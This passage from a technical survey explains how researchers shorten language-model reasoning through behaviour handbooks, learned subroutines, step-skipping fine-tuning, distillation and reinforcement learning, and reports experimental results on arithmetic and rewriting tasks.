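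One test problem is to find the probability that the product of two dice is a multiple of 5. The model writes that either die can show the 5 and that adding the two cases would count a double five twice. It then cites *behavior_inclusion_exclusion*, the instruction to subtract the overlap. That gives 6 + 6 − 1 = 11 of the 36 outcomes.

Didolkar and colleagues tried the handbook in three settings. In the simplest, they gave the model relevant entries along with a new problem. For MATH-500, they built a handbook of 785 behaviours from 1,000 training problems and gave the model the entries on the same topic as the question, such as algebra or geometry. For AIME 2024 and 2025, they built a handbook of 1,457 behaviours from the 60 problems of the two preceding years, and a search program picked the 40 entries whose text was most similar to the question.

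These tests compared the DeepSeek model and Qwen3-32B, each using the handbook, with the same model given an ordinary prompt. The handbook reduced reasoning tokens by up to 46%, with similar or better accuracy. That figure leaves out the tokens the model has to read, but providers usually charge less for these than for generated tokens, and they can process the handbook entries once and reuse the result.

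In the self-improvement setting, the DeepSeek model made 16 short attempts at an AIME 2024 problem, extracted behaviours from them, and tried the problem again with those behaviours as hints. In the baseline, the model criticised and revised one earlier attempt. Behaviours gave up to 10% higher accuracy, but the model wrote more tokens than in the baseline. The comparison was also uneven, because the behaviours drew on all 16 attempts.

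The third setting removes the handbook after training. The DeepSeek model solved a set of problems with behaviours provided, and Didolkar and colleagues fine-tuned four other models on its solutions: Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. The baseline was the same four models fine-tuned on the DeepSeek model's ordinary solutions. At test time, every model saw only the question. On both AIME exams, training on the behaviour-based solutions gave higher accuracy at nearly all length limits, and the models used fewer tokens. This setting avoids spending tokens on reading the handbook, but it leaves no list of entries that a person could inspect or correct.

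Later work found similar savings with stored instructions, usually called skills. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Reasoning Skills*, report fewer reasoning tokens and better results on mathematics and coding. *Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026) gave skills to GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning mode off. Across four benchmarks, the skills recovered 55% to over 100% of the accuracy that reasoning mode adds, with 2.9 to 4.5 times fewer output tokens. With Qwen3.6-27B, skills raised accuracy on only three of the four benchmarks.

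### What a name leaves open

A reader can look up *inclusion_exclusion* and learn what the model was supposed to do, but the name does not determine the steps. For the two dice, one model might count outcomes, as above, and another might add probabilities (1/6 + 1/6 − 1/36 = 11/36). Both follow the instruction, but a third model might cite the name and leave out the subtraction. Each expansion is therefore a new derivation that someone has to check.

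In *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience*, Lei, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much the names contribute. Their method, ARISE, collects an agent's successful attempts, groups recurring steps, and writes up the most frequent groups as subroutines. Each subroutine has a name and a full instruction. A separate call to the model carries it out, given the problem and the request but not the agent's earlier reasoning. The five test tasks included solving murder mysteries, planning meetings and applying the rules on player contracts in American basketball.

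With full instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 78.4%. When Lei and colleagues kept the names but replaced every instruction with the same generic sentence, the average fell to 67.7%. With meaningless names and no instructions, it was 64.2%. So most of the benefit came from the instructions, and good names alone added about 3.5 points.

The names also reflect how a particular model divided a task, rather than natural divisions within it. DeepSeek-V3 split meeting planning into five subroutines, including one for finding travel times and one for checking constraints. Gemini 2.5 Flash, working from its own attempts at the same task, produced a single subroutine that writes the whole schedule. The amount of reasoning hidden by one call can therefore vary greatly with the model that wrote the library.

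A program leaves less room for interpretation than a prose instruction, because ordinary code does the same thing each time it runs on the same input. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) argues that the software around a model can run a program, monitor its execution and store the results, but has little opportunity to verify intermediate states when the reasoning is in plain text. Lei and colleagues compared the formats by giving the agent the same learned procedures as prose to read, as Python functions to run, or as subroutines. The table gives average accuracy over the five tasks.

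| What the agent had | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No learned procedures | 38.8% | 68.2% |
| Prose that it read itself | 51.8% | 66.1% |
| Python functions | 48.3% | 69.8% |
| Prose that a separate model call carried out | 67.4% | 77.7% |

Code did worse than subroutines in nine of the ten combinations of model and task. The Python functions worked by matching keywords and text patterns, which is a poor way to judge whether a suspect had a motive, so the result is weak evidence about procedures that are easy to program. The DeepSeek-V3 comparison is also less well controlled than the other, because the prose and code runs used a different provider from the rest.

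Each subroutine shortens the agent's own record to a call and a result, but the reasoning still happens in the separate call. Learning the library and running the tests cost an average of $3.63 per task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with $1.03 for the agent without learned procedures.

### Who checks the entries

Behaviour handbooks contain both facts and advice. A mathematician can prove an entry that gives the area of a circle as πr². "Count systematically" is advice, which is neither true nor false, so we can only test whether it helps. A fact can still mislead when its entry leaves out the conditions under which it holds.

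Suppose an entry says that the infinite series a + ar + ar² + … has the sum a/(1 − r). This holds only if r is between −1 and 1. For 1 + 2 + 4 + …, the formula gives −1, although the sum grows without limit. A search by topic or similarity will find the entry whether or not the series meets this condition. A Soar rule, by contrast, has conditions that the program tests before applying the rule. In Didolkar and colleagues' method, the model itself has to determine whether an entry applies. It also receives its entries before it starts and cannot look up more while working on the problem.

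Nothing outside the model checks the entries in that handbook. The model is prompted to review whether its solution is correct, but it may miss its own mistakes. For MATH, Didolkar and colleagues kept behaviours from every solution, whether or not its answer was right. In the fine-tuning experiment, only 44.4% of the behaviour-based training solutions and 42.7% of the ordinary ones reached the reference answer. The better results after training show that the behaviours were useful on the whole, but some of them could still be wrong.

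Lei and colleagues do filter attempts, learning only from those with a correct final answer. Some bad reasoning still gets through. The murder mysteries offer two suspects, for example, so an agent that guesses will pass half the time. When they dropped the filter for DeepSeek-V3, accuracy fell by 1 point on the mysteries, 3 on a task about where people think an object is, and 8 on assigning people to jobs. But in a variant where the agent could read the full instructions, dropping the filter raised accuracy on two of the three tasks. These were single runs, so the value of the filter remains uncertain.

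One of the comparison methods, Agent Skill Induction, writes skills as Python code and tests each one by having the agent solve the same problem again. The skill enters the library only if the agent calls it, the code runs without error and the answer is correct. But one success on a familiar problem is weak evidence that the skill will work on a new one.

Metacognitive consolidation relies on a model's verdicts instead of reference answers. In *Beyond Meta-Reasoning* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a model solves the problem, a second looks for the first suspicious step, and a third accepts the answer, corrects it or calls for a new attempt. The system draws lessons from answers that the third copy accepted at once and from problems where it was still calling for a new attempt when the tries ran out. The system gradually drops lessons that recent problems don't support.

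On MATH-500, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 72.7% with an ordinary chain of thought to 85.1%, although it used 1,631 tokens per problem instead of 625. The three roles reached 79.2% without the accumulated lessons, so the verdicts were good enough to produce helpful lessons on average. But if the second and third copies miss an error in the first answer, the system stores that answer among its best examples.

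Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RLAD*, test usefulness directly. They train one model to write reasoning abstractions, which are short notes on facts and methods that might help with a given problem, and another to solve the problem using them. An abstraction z is good for a problem x if it raises the solver's expected accuracy:

E[accuracy | x, z] > E[accuracy | x]

To prepare the first model, they collected abstractions from a stronger one and discarded any that did not increase the success rate. Then they used reinforcement learning, with the solver's average success as the abstraction writer's reward. The solver gets no reward for a correct answer without an abstraction, which encourages it to use them.

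An abstraction that gave away the answer would score very well, so Qu and colleagues tell the model that writes abstractions not to reveal the solution and have another model check for leaked answers. After this training, the small model Qwen3-1.7B solved 42.5% of AIME 2025 problems with abstractions and 38.0% without them. Ordinary reinforcement learning without abstractions reached 37.9%.

Qu and colleagues also tested whether solvers follow the abstractions they receive. A language model judged 200 pairs of abstraction and solution, and it rated solutions as matching the abstraction they had received more often than an unrelated one. This is evidence that the abstractions influence the written reasoning, though the test covered only the text, not the computation behind it.

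A useful abstraction can still contain an error. The one that Qu and colleagues present as typical is about least common multiples. Its general rule, to write each divisor as a list of prime exponents and look at the largest exponent of each prime, is correct. But its worked example allows only the exponent pairs (0,0), (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3) for the primes 2 and 5, and describes choosing some of them to get a least common multiple of 2³ × 5². No choice works, because the only pair with a 3 for the prime 2 also has a 3 for the prime 5. The solver's reasoning uses the general rule, so a reward for the final answer does not train the writer to correct the example.

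## Models trained to skip steps, and whether they can restore them

Supertokens and handbooks shorten phrases and methods, but the model still writes out its calculations. Developers can also train a model to skip some calculations. They collect short solutions, usually from the model itself, keep those that pass a check, and fine-tune the model on them. The model's abilities afterwards depend largely on what the check tests and whether the long solutions stay in the training data.

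### Asking for fewer steps

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, ran an early experiment of this kind. A language model has no motive to save time or effort, so Liu and colleagues told it how many steps to use. Their method is a loop:

1. Fine-tune the model on full solutions, each labelled with its length, as in "Solve it in 4 steps".
2. Give the model the same problems and ask for one or two steps fewer.
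3. Keep the solutions that are short enough and reach the correct answer.
4. Mix them with the full solutions, fine-tune again, and return to step 2.

Researchers call this kind of training rejection fine-tuning because it rejects every solution with a wrong answer. The step-count label is impractical outside the experiment, since nobody knows in advance how many steps a new problem needs. Liu and colleagues therefore trained another model on each round's mixture without the labels, and tested that model.

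One task is to solve an equation for x. For A × B × x × C − D / F = 0, the full solution has four steps:

1. A × B × x × C = D / F
2. A × B × x = D / F / C
3. B × x = D / F / C / A
4. x = D / F / C / A / B

The two-step solution goes straight from the first line to the last because its second step is a macro step that divides by C, A and B at once. In the experiment, unfamiliar symbols replaced the letters and operators, so the model could not rely on algebra it already knew. The other two tasks were adding numbers column by column and working out which way someone is facing after a series of turns.

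When Liu and colleagues first asked Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, to skip one step of algebra, it always used the number of steps they requested, but only 8.14% of its answers were correct (about 430 of 5,308). When they asked it to skip two steps, 2.77% were correct. These few correct solutions were enough to start the loop, and eventually over 90% of the short solutions were correct. On the other two tasks, the model ignored the request, so Liu and colleagues added some short solutions of their own, merging two columns of an addition into one step or leaving out a pair of turns that cancel, such as right and then left.

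The table compares two versions of Llama 2 7B, one trained only on full solutions and the other after five rounds of the loop. The training problems had up to 7 variables, 3 digits or 10 turns. The longer problems had 8 or 9 variables, one number of 4 to 7 digits, or 11 to 20 turns. The longest had 10 to 14 variables, two numbers of 4 to 7 digits, or 21 to 30 turns.

| Task and training | Steps per problem (usual length) | Accuracy, usual length | Accuracy, longer | Accuracy, longest |
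|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, full solutions | 3.19 | 99.9% | 85.9% | 7.9% |
| Algebra, after five rounds | 2.43 | 99.8% | 90.7% | 8.1% |
| Addition, full solutions | 2.86 | 100% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Addition, after five rounds | 1.46 | 99.2% | 14.0% | 4.8% |
| Directions, full solutions | 7.01 | 100% | 90.0% | 42.0% |
| Directions, after five rounds | 6.45 | 100% | 89.3% | 51.8% |

On problems of the usual length, the model used fewer steps and stayed about as accurate. It also improved on some longer problems, but it still got 86% of the longer additions wrong and made no real progress on the longest equations. Results on long problems were unstable. For the longest series of turns, accuracy fell to 29% after the first round before recovering.

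More training alone does not explain the improvement in addition. Liu and colleagues gave another copy of the model extra passes over the full solutions, and its accuracy on the longer additions stayed at zero. One of their examples suggests that merging steps can help by leaving fewer places where the model can lose track of a digit. Working on 3909 + 641 one column at a time, a model lost a digit and answered 1031. In the short version, it added 9 + 1 to get 10 and carried the 1, then handled the next two columns together as 90 + 64 + 1 = 155, and reached the correct answer, 4550.

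The full solutions in the mixture also improved accuracy. When Liu and colleagues trained phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on the short algebra solutions alone, it used even fewer steps than with the mixture (1.94 on average, compared with 2.75), but its accuracy fell from 99.0% to 93.7% on the longer problems and from 11.1% to 7.9% on the longest.

Skipping did not clearly carry over from one task to another. In a further test, phi-3-mini learned short solutions for two tasks but only full solutions for the third. On the third task, it used nearly as many steps as a model that had seen no short solutions. Its accuracy on longer equations rose from 44.5% to 56.9%, but it had also trained on more examples.

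### What the answer filter lets through

The filter in this loop is an outcome check, so a solution with a false line can pass if its final answer is correct. For example, if the model writes the false line A × B × x × C = D × F and then the correct answer x = D / F / C / A / B, both lines enter the training data. When Liu and colleagues built the full solutions for algebra, they caught such errors by using a computer algebra program to confirm that every line was equivalent to the final answer. They applied only the outcome check to the short solutions.

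They did check individual lines of the additions after training, and found that the merged additions became more accurate over successive rounds. This is some evidence of step validity, from a task where each line is a small sum.

The method shortened solutions much less on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. Over five rounds, the average number of steps fell only from 4.23 to 4.08 on problems of up to four steps, and accuracy went from 79.9% to 78.4%. When Liu and colleagues examined the solutions with skipped steps, they found frequent errors in the intermediate steps, which accuracy alone would not have revealed.

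### Agreement in place of known answers

An answer filter requires a list of correct answers, but Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) did not use such a list in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*. The title borrows psychologists' names for slow, deliberate thinking (System 2) and fast, intuitive thinking (System 1). In the paper, System 2 is any procedure in which a model generates intermediate text, and System 1 is the same model answering directly. Distillation means training a model to reproduce the results of a slower procedure or a larger model.

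Yu and colleagues ran the slow procedure on many questions, threw away the intermediate text, and fine-tuned the model to give the same answers directly. They filtered the answers in two ways. In one, they sampled several answers to each question and kept the majority answer, or dropped the question if there was no majority. In the other, they changed the question in a way that should not affect the answer, and dropped the question if the answer changed. For example, a model judging which of two replies is better should pick the same one when their order is swapped.

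They tried this on four procedures with Llama-2-70B-chat:

- Rephrase and Respond restates the question in more detail before answering it.
- System 2 Attention first rewrites the question to remove bias and irrelevant material.
- Branch-Solve-Merge judges two replies by listing criteria, scoring the replies on each, and combining the scores.
- The fourth procedure was an ordinary chain of thought.

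In the table, the figures for judging replies show how often the model agreed with human judges, and the others show accuracy.

| Procedure and task | Direct answer before training | Slow procedure | Direct answer after training | Tokens, slow procedure → after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond, joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 42 → 26 |
| Rephrase and Respond, tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 112 → 50 |
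| System 2 Attention, trivia with biased prompts | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 147 → 56 |
| Branch-Solve-Merge, judging replies | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 2,118 → 4 |
| Chain of thought, GSM8K | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% | 270 → 18 |

Distillation worked for the first three procedures, and in three of their four tests the trained model did better than the procedure it had learned from. It failed for the chain of thought, where a model trained on 7,461 questions and answers was no better at word problems than a model that had seen only eight examples of questions with answers.

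Agreement is a weaker test than a known answer because a model can make the same mistake repeatedly. When Yu and colleagues compared their filtered GSM8K answers with the correct ones, only 56.81% matched. But wrong training answers probably don't explain the whole failure. On the last-letter task, the slow procedure was right less than half the time, and a model trained on its unfiltered answers still reached 87.5%. The tasks also differ, since a model can read off each last letter separately, while in a word problem each number usually depends on the one before it. *Distilling System 2 into System 1* offers only the general explanation that mathematics needs a very different kind of reasoning from the other tasks. Yu and colleagues also removed every step at once, whereas Deng and colleagues remove them gradually.

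None of these distilled models learned from the intermediate text, so nothing in their training data would help them expand an answer into steps. A judge model that outputs four tokens may give better verdicts than one that outputs two thousand, but a reader can't see which criteria it used.

### Testing for the answer after each sentence

Current methods still filter reasoning by whether the model's answer is correct. *SKIP* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this filter throughout a chain of thought, inserting the words "The answer is" after each sentence and making the model answer at that point. If the model answers correctly at both an early point and a later one, the shorter version becomes the preferred example; if only the later answer is correct, the longer version does. *SKIP* then trains the model with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred text more likely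 and the rejected text less likely.

In one example, a teacher with $100 buys three calculators for $8, $16 and $48, and the model must find how much is left. After the sentence that lists the prices, it can already answer correctly, working out 100 − 72 = 28 in a single line. If it has to answer after the next sentence, which adds up the prices, it answers 72. After the subtraction, it answers 28 again. The addition was correct and necessary even though the answer right after it was wrong, so this kind of test shows when a model is ready to answer but not whether its latest step was valid.

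On GSM8K, the method cut Llama-3.1-8B's chains from 240 tokens to 119, and accuracy fell from 85.5% to 84.4%. The choice of examples made a large difference. Lin and colleagues normally prefer a shorter correct version only if the model answered wrongly at an even earlier point, a sign that the problem needed some reasoning. Without this condition, the chains became even shorter, but in one configuration accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 47.8% to 43.7%. Lin and colleagues suspect that the easy problems taught the model to think too little.

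The same approach works at a much larger scale. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model whose chains became very long and repetitive during a first stage of reinforcement learning. Its developers took the shortest correct attempt at each problem, had the model remove anything it classified as redundant, and trained on the result. Selecting correct attempts is an outcome check, but the removal relies on the model's own classification, so it could delete a necessary step by mistake.

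### Three ways to write the same chain

It is hard to say exactly what the model skipped in these experiments. In *Zipping the Thought*, Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) used artificial problems in which they could fix the size of every step. Each problem is a list of statements such as "The number of harps equals the number of cats times 2". The statements are shuffled, and some are irrelevant. The model has to find the starting value and apply additions, subtractions and multiplications in the right order.

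All the arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. For example, 12 × 2 is 24, which becomes 1. This keeps the numbers small however long the problem is. It also makes guessing easy to recognise, because a random guess among the 23 possible answers is right about 4.3% of the time.

Matsutani and colleagues compare three ways of writing a chain. An explicit chain shows every operation and value. A composed chain puts several operations on one line and leaves out the values in between. An implicit chain shows only the last operation of each group. The table shows all three for one of their problems, which starts with 1 and applies × 3, × 4, × 2 and − 1.

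| Type of chain | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Explicit | 1 × 3 = 3, 3 × 4 = 12, 12 × 2 = 1, 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Composed, in pairs | 1 × 3 × 4 = 12, 12 × 2 − 1 = 0 |
| Implicit, in pairs | 3 × 4 = 12, 1 − 1 = 0 |

Both short chains have a granularity of 2, but the composed one is easier to check. Its line 1 × 3 × 4 = 12 lists both operations, so anyone can expand it exactly and test it for step validity. The implicit chain's line 3 × 4 = 12 is true, but the chain doesn't show where the 3 came from, so a checker has to go back to the problem and redo the missing multiplication.

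### One operation left over

The researchers trained the models on problems with 8, 16 and 24 operations, then tested them on longer ones with up to 104. The first tests used only multiples of 8 operations, which divide evenly into pairs, and models trained on pairs could solve these longer problems. In one set of tests with 96 operations, Qwen2.5-3B solved 94.5% of problems with explicit chains, 92.3% with composed chains and 87.6% with implicit ones. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did best with composed chains, solving 90.5%, compared with 79.1% with explicit ones.

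The next test used problems with an odd number of operations, from 25 to 103. A problem with 25 operations makes twelve pairs with one operation left over, but every step the model saw in fine-tuning covered two operations. If the model invents an extra operation to complete the last pair, or stops one operation early, its answer can be right only by coincidence. Models using either kind of short chain scored close to the 1-in-23 chance level on these problems, even though they could solve even-numbered problems of similar length.

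This directly tests whether a model that has learned a macro step can still do its parts separately. A person who can work out 12 × 2 − 1 in one go can also work out 12 × 2. After fine-tuning on pairs of steps, these models could not use one step of a pair on its own when a problem required it. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning cannot break steps down into smaller ones than those in the training data.

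They then applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts each problem several times and an automatic check of the final answer determines which attempts to reward. The training problems had 9, 11, 13 or 15 operations, and the models were never shown a chain with a single-operation step. Both models learned to solve problems with an odd number of operations, including the much longer ones in the test. Because the models sample their attempts at random, some attempts depart from the strict pairing of operations, and the reward reinforces the departures that lead to correct answers.

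Early in this training, the chains suddenly grew longer just as the rewards began to rise, and later they shortened again. This did not happen when Matsutani and colleagues trained on even-numbered problems. They think the models first broke many pairs into single steps, then returned to pairs for everything except the last operation. Reinforcement learning split some macro steps here, but it can also create them without examples to copy.

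In their finished chains, the models handled the last operation of one 25-operation problem differently. The first twelve pairs give 10, which leaves only + 2. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on composed chains, wrote 10 + 2 = 12, a genuine single step. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 10 × 1 + 2 = 12, which kept the step a pair by adding a multiplication that changes nothing and is not in the problem. An outcome check accepts both, as does a step check that tests only the arithmetic. A step check that compares each operation with the problem would reject Llama's step.

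Models trained on implicit chains learned to handle the leftover operation sooner than models trained on composed chains. Matsutani and colleagues attribute this to the stricter format of the composed chains. In an implicit chain, a line that covers one operation looks the same as a line that covers two, so the model doesn't have to learn a new format.

The experiment is a limited test of expansion. Nobody gave a model the line 1 × 3 × 4 = 12 and asked it to fill in the missing intermediate result, 3. The models only had to handle one operation that did not fit, and they needed more training to do it. They had also seen a lot of ordinary arithmetic before the experiment, so reinforcement learning may have restored their access to an old skill rather than taught them to extract a single step from a pair.

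Matsutani and colleagues also fine-tuned one model on answers alone, with no reasoning chain, and then gave it the same reinforcement learning. Its rewards did not improve, which shows that the written steps mattered. Reinforcement learning could repair a chain whose steps were slightly too large, but in this experiment it could not teach a model to write a chain after the model had been trained to give only answers.

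### Keeping the long form available

A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by keeping full solutions in the training data, as Liu and colleagues did. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) tested the idea on general reasoning tasks by training smaller models on the output of a larger one. Models trained only on final answers were fast but could not use extra reasoning, even when explicitly told to think longer. Models trained on a random mixture of bare answers and full reasoning could answer quickly and could also use extra reasoning. When these models were asked for full reasoning, their accuracy was 34.7% if full reasoning made up 20% of the training examples and 37.5% if it made up 60%. The larger share also made the responses longer.

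Soar also keeps its primitive rules and can show which of them a learned rule replaced. A language model trained on both long and short solutions can write a long one on request, but nothing links that solution to a short one the model wrote earlier.

Some models can fill gaps in a chain without special training. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) removed steps from chains of thought and had various models finish the problems. Accuracy fell by only about 2% on average. In one example, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 identified and wrote out the missing steps, then completed the solution. Missing steps lowered accuracy by 15% for Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral AI. In one case, it received a chain that broke off at "Therefore, the answer is:" and guessed 17. A capable model can therefore often expand a short chain into a longer one that a step check can test, although the longer chain is a new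 derivation.

### How much data shorter chains need

Short chains use fewer tokens, but they take more training to learn. Matsutani and colleagues trained eight Qwen and Llama models, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, on up to 768,000 problems. Across the sizes they tested, models needed more training examples to reach the same accuracy when the chains had larger steps. A likely reason is that the model has more to learn for each line. Three kinds of operation make nine ordered pairs and 81 sequences of four, before counting the different numbers involved.

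Another experiment tested whether repeating a small set of examples can replace a large set. One group of models was trained on 384,000 problems once each, and another on 6,000 problems 64 times each, with the same amount of computation. The variety of the larger set helped composed and implicit chains more than explicit ones.

A third group saw the 6,000 problems only once, which isolates the effect of repetition. Repetition made models trained on composed chains more accurate on long problems and models trained on implicit chains less accurate. The implicit models could still do well on problems of the length they were trained on, but their accuracy fell further as the problems became longer. Matsutani and colleagues take this as a sign of memorisation. An implicit line omits some of the operations that produced its result, so a model can learn to reproduce familiar lines without learning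 those operations. The researchers advise developers with few examples to repeat composed chains but not implicit ones.

The order of the steps also affects how well models handle longer problems. Besides chains that run forward from the starting value, the researchers tried chains that run backward from the quantity being asked for, and hierarchical chains that first combine groups of operations into formulas. In one hierarchical chain, the model reduces four operations to 6x − 5 and then substitutes the value of x. This formula is a strong form of macro step because it works for any x. But models trained on hierarchical chains with 8 and 16 operations failed on problems with 32 or more. Forward and backward chains both worked on longer problems, though backward chains needed more training data. A hierarchical chain requires the model to keep track of several unfinished results at once,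 while a forward chain passes on only one number at a time.

These findings all come from artificial arithmetic. To test whether they hold for ordinary mathematics, Matsutani and colleagues had another model, Qwen3.5-Flash, rewrite the solutions to 5,586 of the harder MATH training problems in composed or implicit style, at about a third to a sixth of the original length. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on each version and tested it on three sets of mathematics problems at three points during training. The short versions again needed more training data than the full solutions.

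This supports the finding about quantity, but not the others. The mathematics experiment did not compare repetition with variety for the same amount of training, and it included neither reinforcement learning nor a counterpart to the odd-length test. The two styles were also less distinct than in the arithmetic experiment. Qwen3.5-Flash was told to combine neighbouring steps and remove minor intermediate values in composed solutions, and to leave out routine algebra in implicit ones. Neither instruction fixed the number of operations per line. The solutions probably contain steps of many sizes, including single operations, so a model trained on them may be less likely to fail when one operation is left over.

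## Shortcuts found by reinforcement learning in a rewriting task

Reinforcement learning taught models to split merged steps in the arithmetic experiments of Matsutani and colleagues. It can also teach a model to merge steps that it has only seen one at a time. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) showed this in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, using an artificial task in which a program can check every step. The model never saw an example of a shortcut, and its reward depended on the final result.

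### Contracting a word to one letter

The task uses words written in a 20-letter alphabet. For each letter, a grammar lists one to three strings of two to six letters that the letter can stand for. The model can lengthen a word by replacing a letter with one of its strings, or contract it by replacing a string with its letter. Suppose "c" can stand for "ae" and "a" can stand for "bc". Then the model can contract "bae" to "bc" by replacing "ae" with "c", and then contract "bc" to "a".

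Abdulsalam and colleagues first trained a small transformer on random chains of 5 to 50 steps, which lengthened and shortened words without working toward a goal. The model could learn the rules from these chains, but each step applied only one rule, so it never saw two applied in a single step.

They then gave it problems to solve. To make a problem, they picked a target letter, lengthened it several times and gave the model the resulting word, which it had to contract back to the target. On each line, the model writes the current word, the rule it is applying and the new word. For example, "bbimrgdg" contracts to "b" in four lines:

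1. "imr" becomes q, which leaves "bbqgdg".
2. "gd" becomes j, which leaves "bbqjg".
3. "bb" becomes s, which leaves "sqjg".
4. "sqjg" becomes b.

The model had only 256 tokens for each solution. A solution that applies one rule per line fits within this limit only at the easiest of the five difficulty levels, so the model had to shorten its solutions at the other four. If the limit were three lines, for example, the solution above would be too long. But "imr", "gd" and "bb" don't overlap, so a model could contract all three in one line and finish in two lines.

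A solution earns a reward of 1 if it has the right format, each line starts with the word that ended the line before, and the last word is the target letter. Otherwise it earns 0. The reward program does not check whether any line follows the grammar.

### Valid and spurious shortcuts

After training, Abdulsalam and colleagues sorted the model's contractions into four classes. The examples in this table use the two rules above, "ae" → c and "bc" → a.

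| Class | What one line does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | Applies one rule | bae → bc |
| Macro | Applies rules in sequence, with a later rule using the result of an earlier one | bae → a |
| Parallel | Applies independent rules to separate parts of the word | aebc → ca |
| Spurious | Makes a change that the rules do not justify | bae → c |

Unlike spurious rewrites, macro and parallel rewrites have step validity. A program can identify the spurious ones by trying every sequence of contractions. This search always ends because each contraction shortens the word.

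Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5% of held-out problems when given 1,024 attempts at each, and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at those levels with only 16 attempts. The model had originally learned from meandering chains of steps, and on most problems even a perfect series of primitive steps would have exceeded the token limit, so its low starting score doesn't mean it lacked the rules.

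At first, the model mainly got better at primitive contractions. Macro rewrites, which are the shortcuts, began to increase near iteration 5,000 and overtook primitive rewrites near iteration 12,500. Later in training, the model had settled on a stock of macro rewrites and mostly reused those.

Abdulsalam and colleagues call this chunking, as Soar's designers did. Unlike Soar, this model keeps no record of the steps a shortcut replaces, so expanding "bae" → "a" requires searching the grammar for rules that connect the two words.

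### Learning from failures as well as successes

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning. Both methods sampled four attempts at each problem from the current model. Results with rejection fine-tuning improved quickly and then levelled off.

The model trained this way also found macro and parallel rewrites, though fewer of them. It wrote many more spurious rewrites, and these remained a large share of its shortcuts throughout training. The problem was therefore that the model did not get rid of bad shortcuts, rather than that it explored too few.

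The reinforcement learning method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematical models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the idea as comparing several answers to the same question. Each attempt i gets a reward rᵢ, and GRPO converts it into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

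Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. If all the attempts in a group succeed or all fail, their rewards are equal and the group has no effect on training.

In an invented group of four attempts to contract "bae" to "a", the rewrite "bae" → "be" is spurious because no rule turns "ae" into "e".

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
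|---|---|---|
| bae → a | 1 | +1 |
| bae → be → a | 1 | +1 |
| bae → be → c | 0 | −1 |
| bae → be → e | 0 | −1 |

The second attempt reaches the right letter through two false steps whose errors cancel. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the first two attempts, so half of its examples train the model to write "bae" → "be". GRPO uses all four attempts. The false rewrite appears in one attempt with an advantage of +1 and two with −1. These sum to −1, so training makes the false rewrite less likely. The valid macro rewrite's advantages sum to +1, so it becomes more likely.

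Abdulsalam and colleagues derive the general rule. Take a group of G attempts, of which n succeed. If a feature appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures, the direction of the change depends on the sign of

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

For "bae" → "be", this is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2. Rejection fine-tuning has only the first term, k⁺/n, which can never be negative.

GRPO does not check whether a step is valid. In the same group, the false step "be" → "a" appears only in a success, so it is reinforced as much as the valid macro. The correction has to come from other groups, and usually will, because a false rewrite tends to lead to the wrong letter.

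The formula leaves out several parts of the training procedure, and Abdulsalam and colleagues offer it only as an argument about direction. They also show that with unlimited attempts and very small updates, rejection fine-tuning would change the model in the same direction as reinforcement learning. In their account, the gap between the two methods arises because real training repeatedly copies a few successes, including any errors they contain.

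### How much the failures matter

Studies of other tasks have found different sizes for this effect. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models on only their successes or only their failures. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, reached 94.0% on the MATH benchmark after training on failures alone and 93.9% after training with GRPO. Training on successes alone did not improve its score.

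*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller gap. Its best method that trained only on successes averaged 56.1% on three sets of mathematics problems, compared with 56.3% for GRPO. As in the rewriting task, training on successes improved the model faster at first, but GRPO overtook it later. Xiong and colleagues had about 860,000 problems to draw on and kept sampling new attempts from the improving model.

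The source of the attempts does make a difference. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained the base version of Qwen3-4B on 73 problems about filtering and counting numbers. On 300 new problems, the model scored 67.3% before training and 77.8% after GRPO. Rejection fine-tuning on attempts sampled once from the original model lowered the score slightly, to 66.9%. Three rounds of rejection fine-tuning, with new attempts each time, reached 70.1%, which closed about 30% of the gap between the single round and GRPO.

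The rest of the gap could come from learning from failures, but GRPO also refreshed its attempts 300 times, used a larger learning rate and sampled more attempts. Chaudhry's experiment does not separate these causes. *AsyncWebRL* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, also attributes GRPO's lead to learning from failures, but acknowledges that it ran no experiment to isolate that effect. The rewriting task provides a direct count of the invalid steps each method leaves, which accuracy scores cannot provide.

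### What the model must already know

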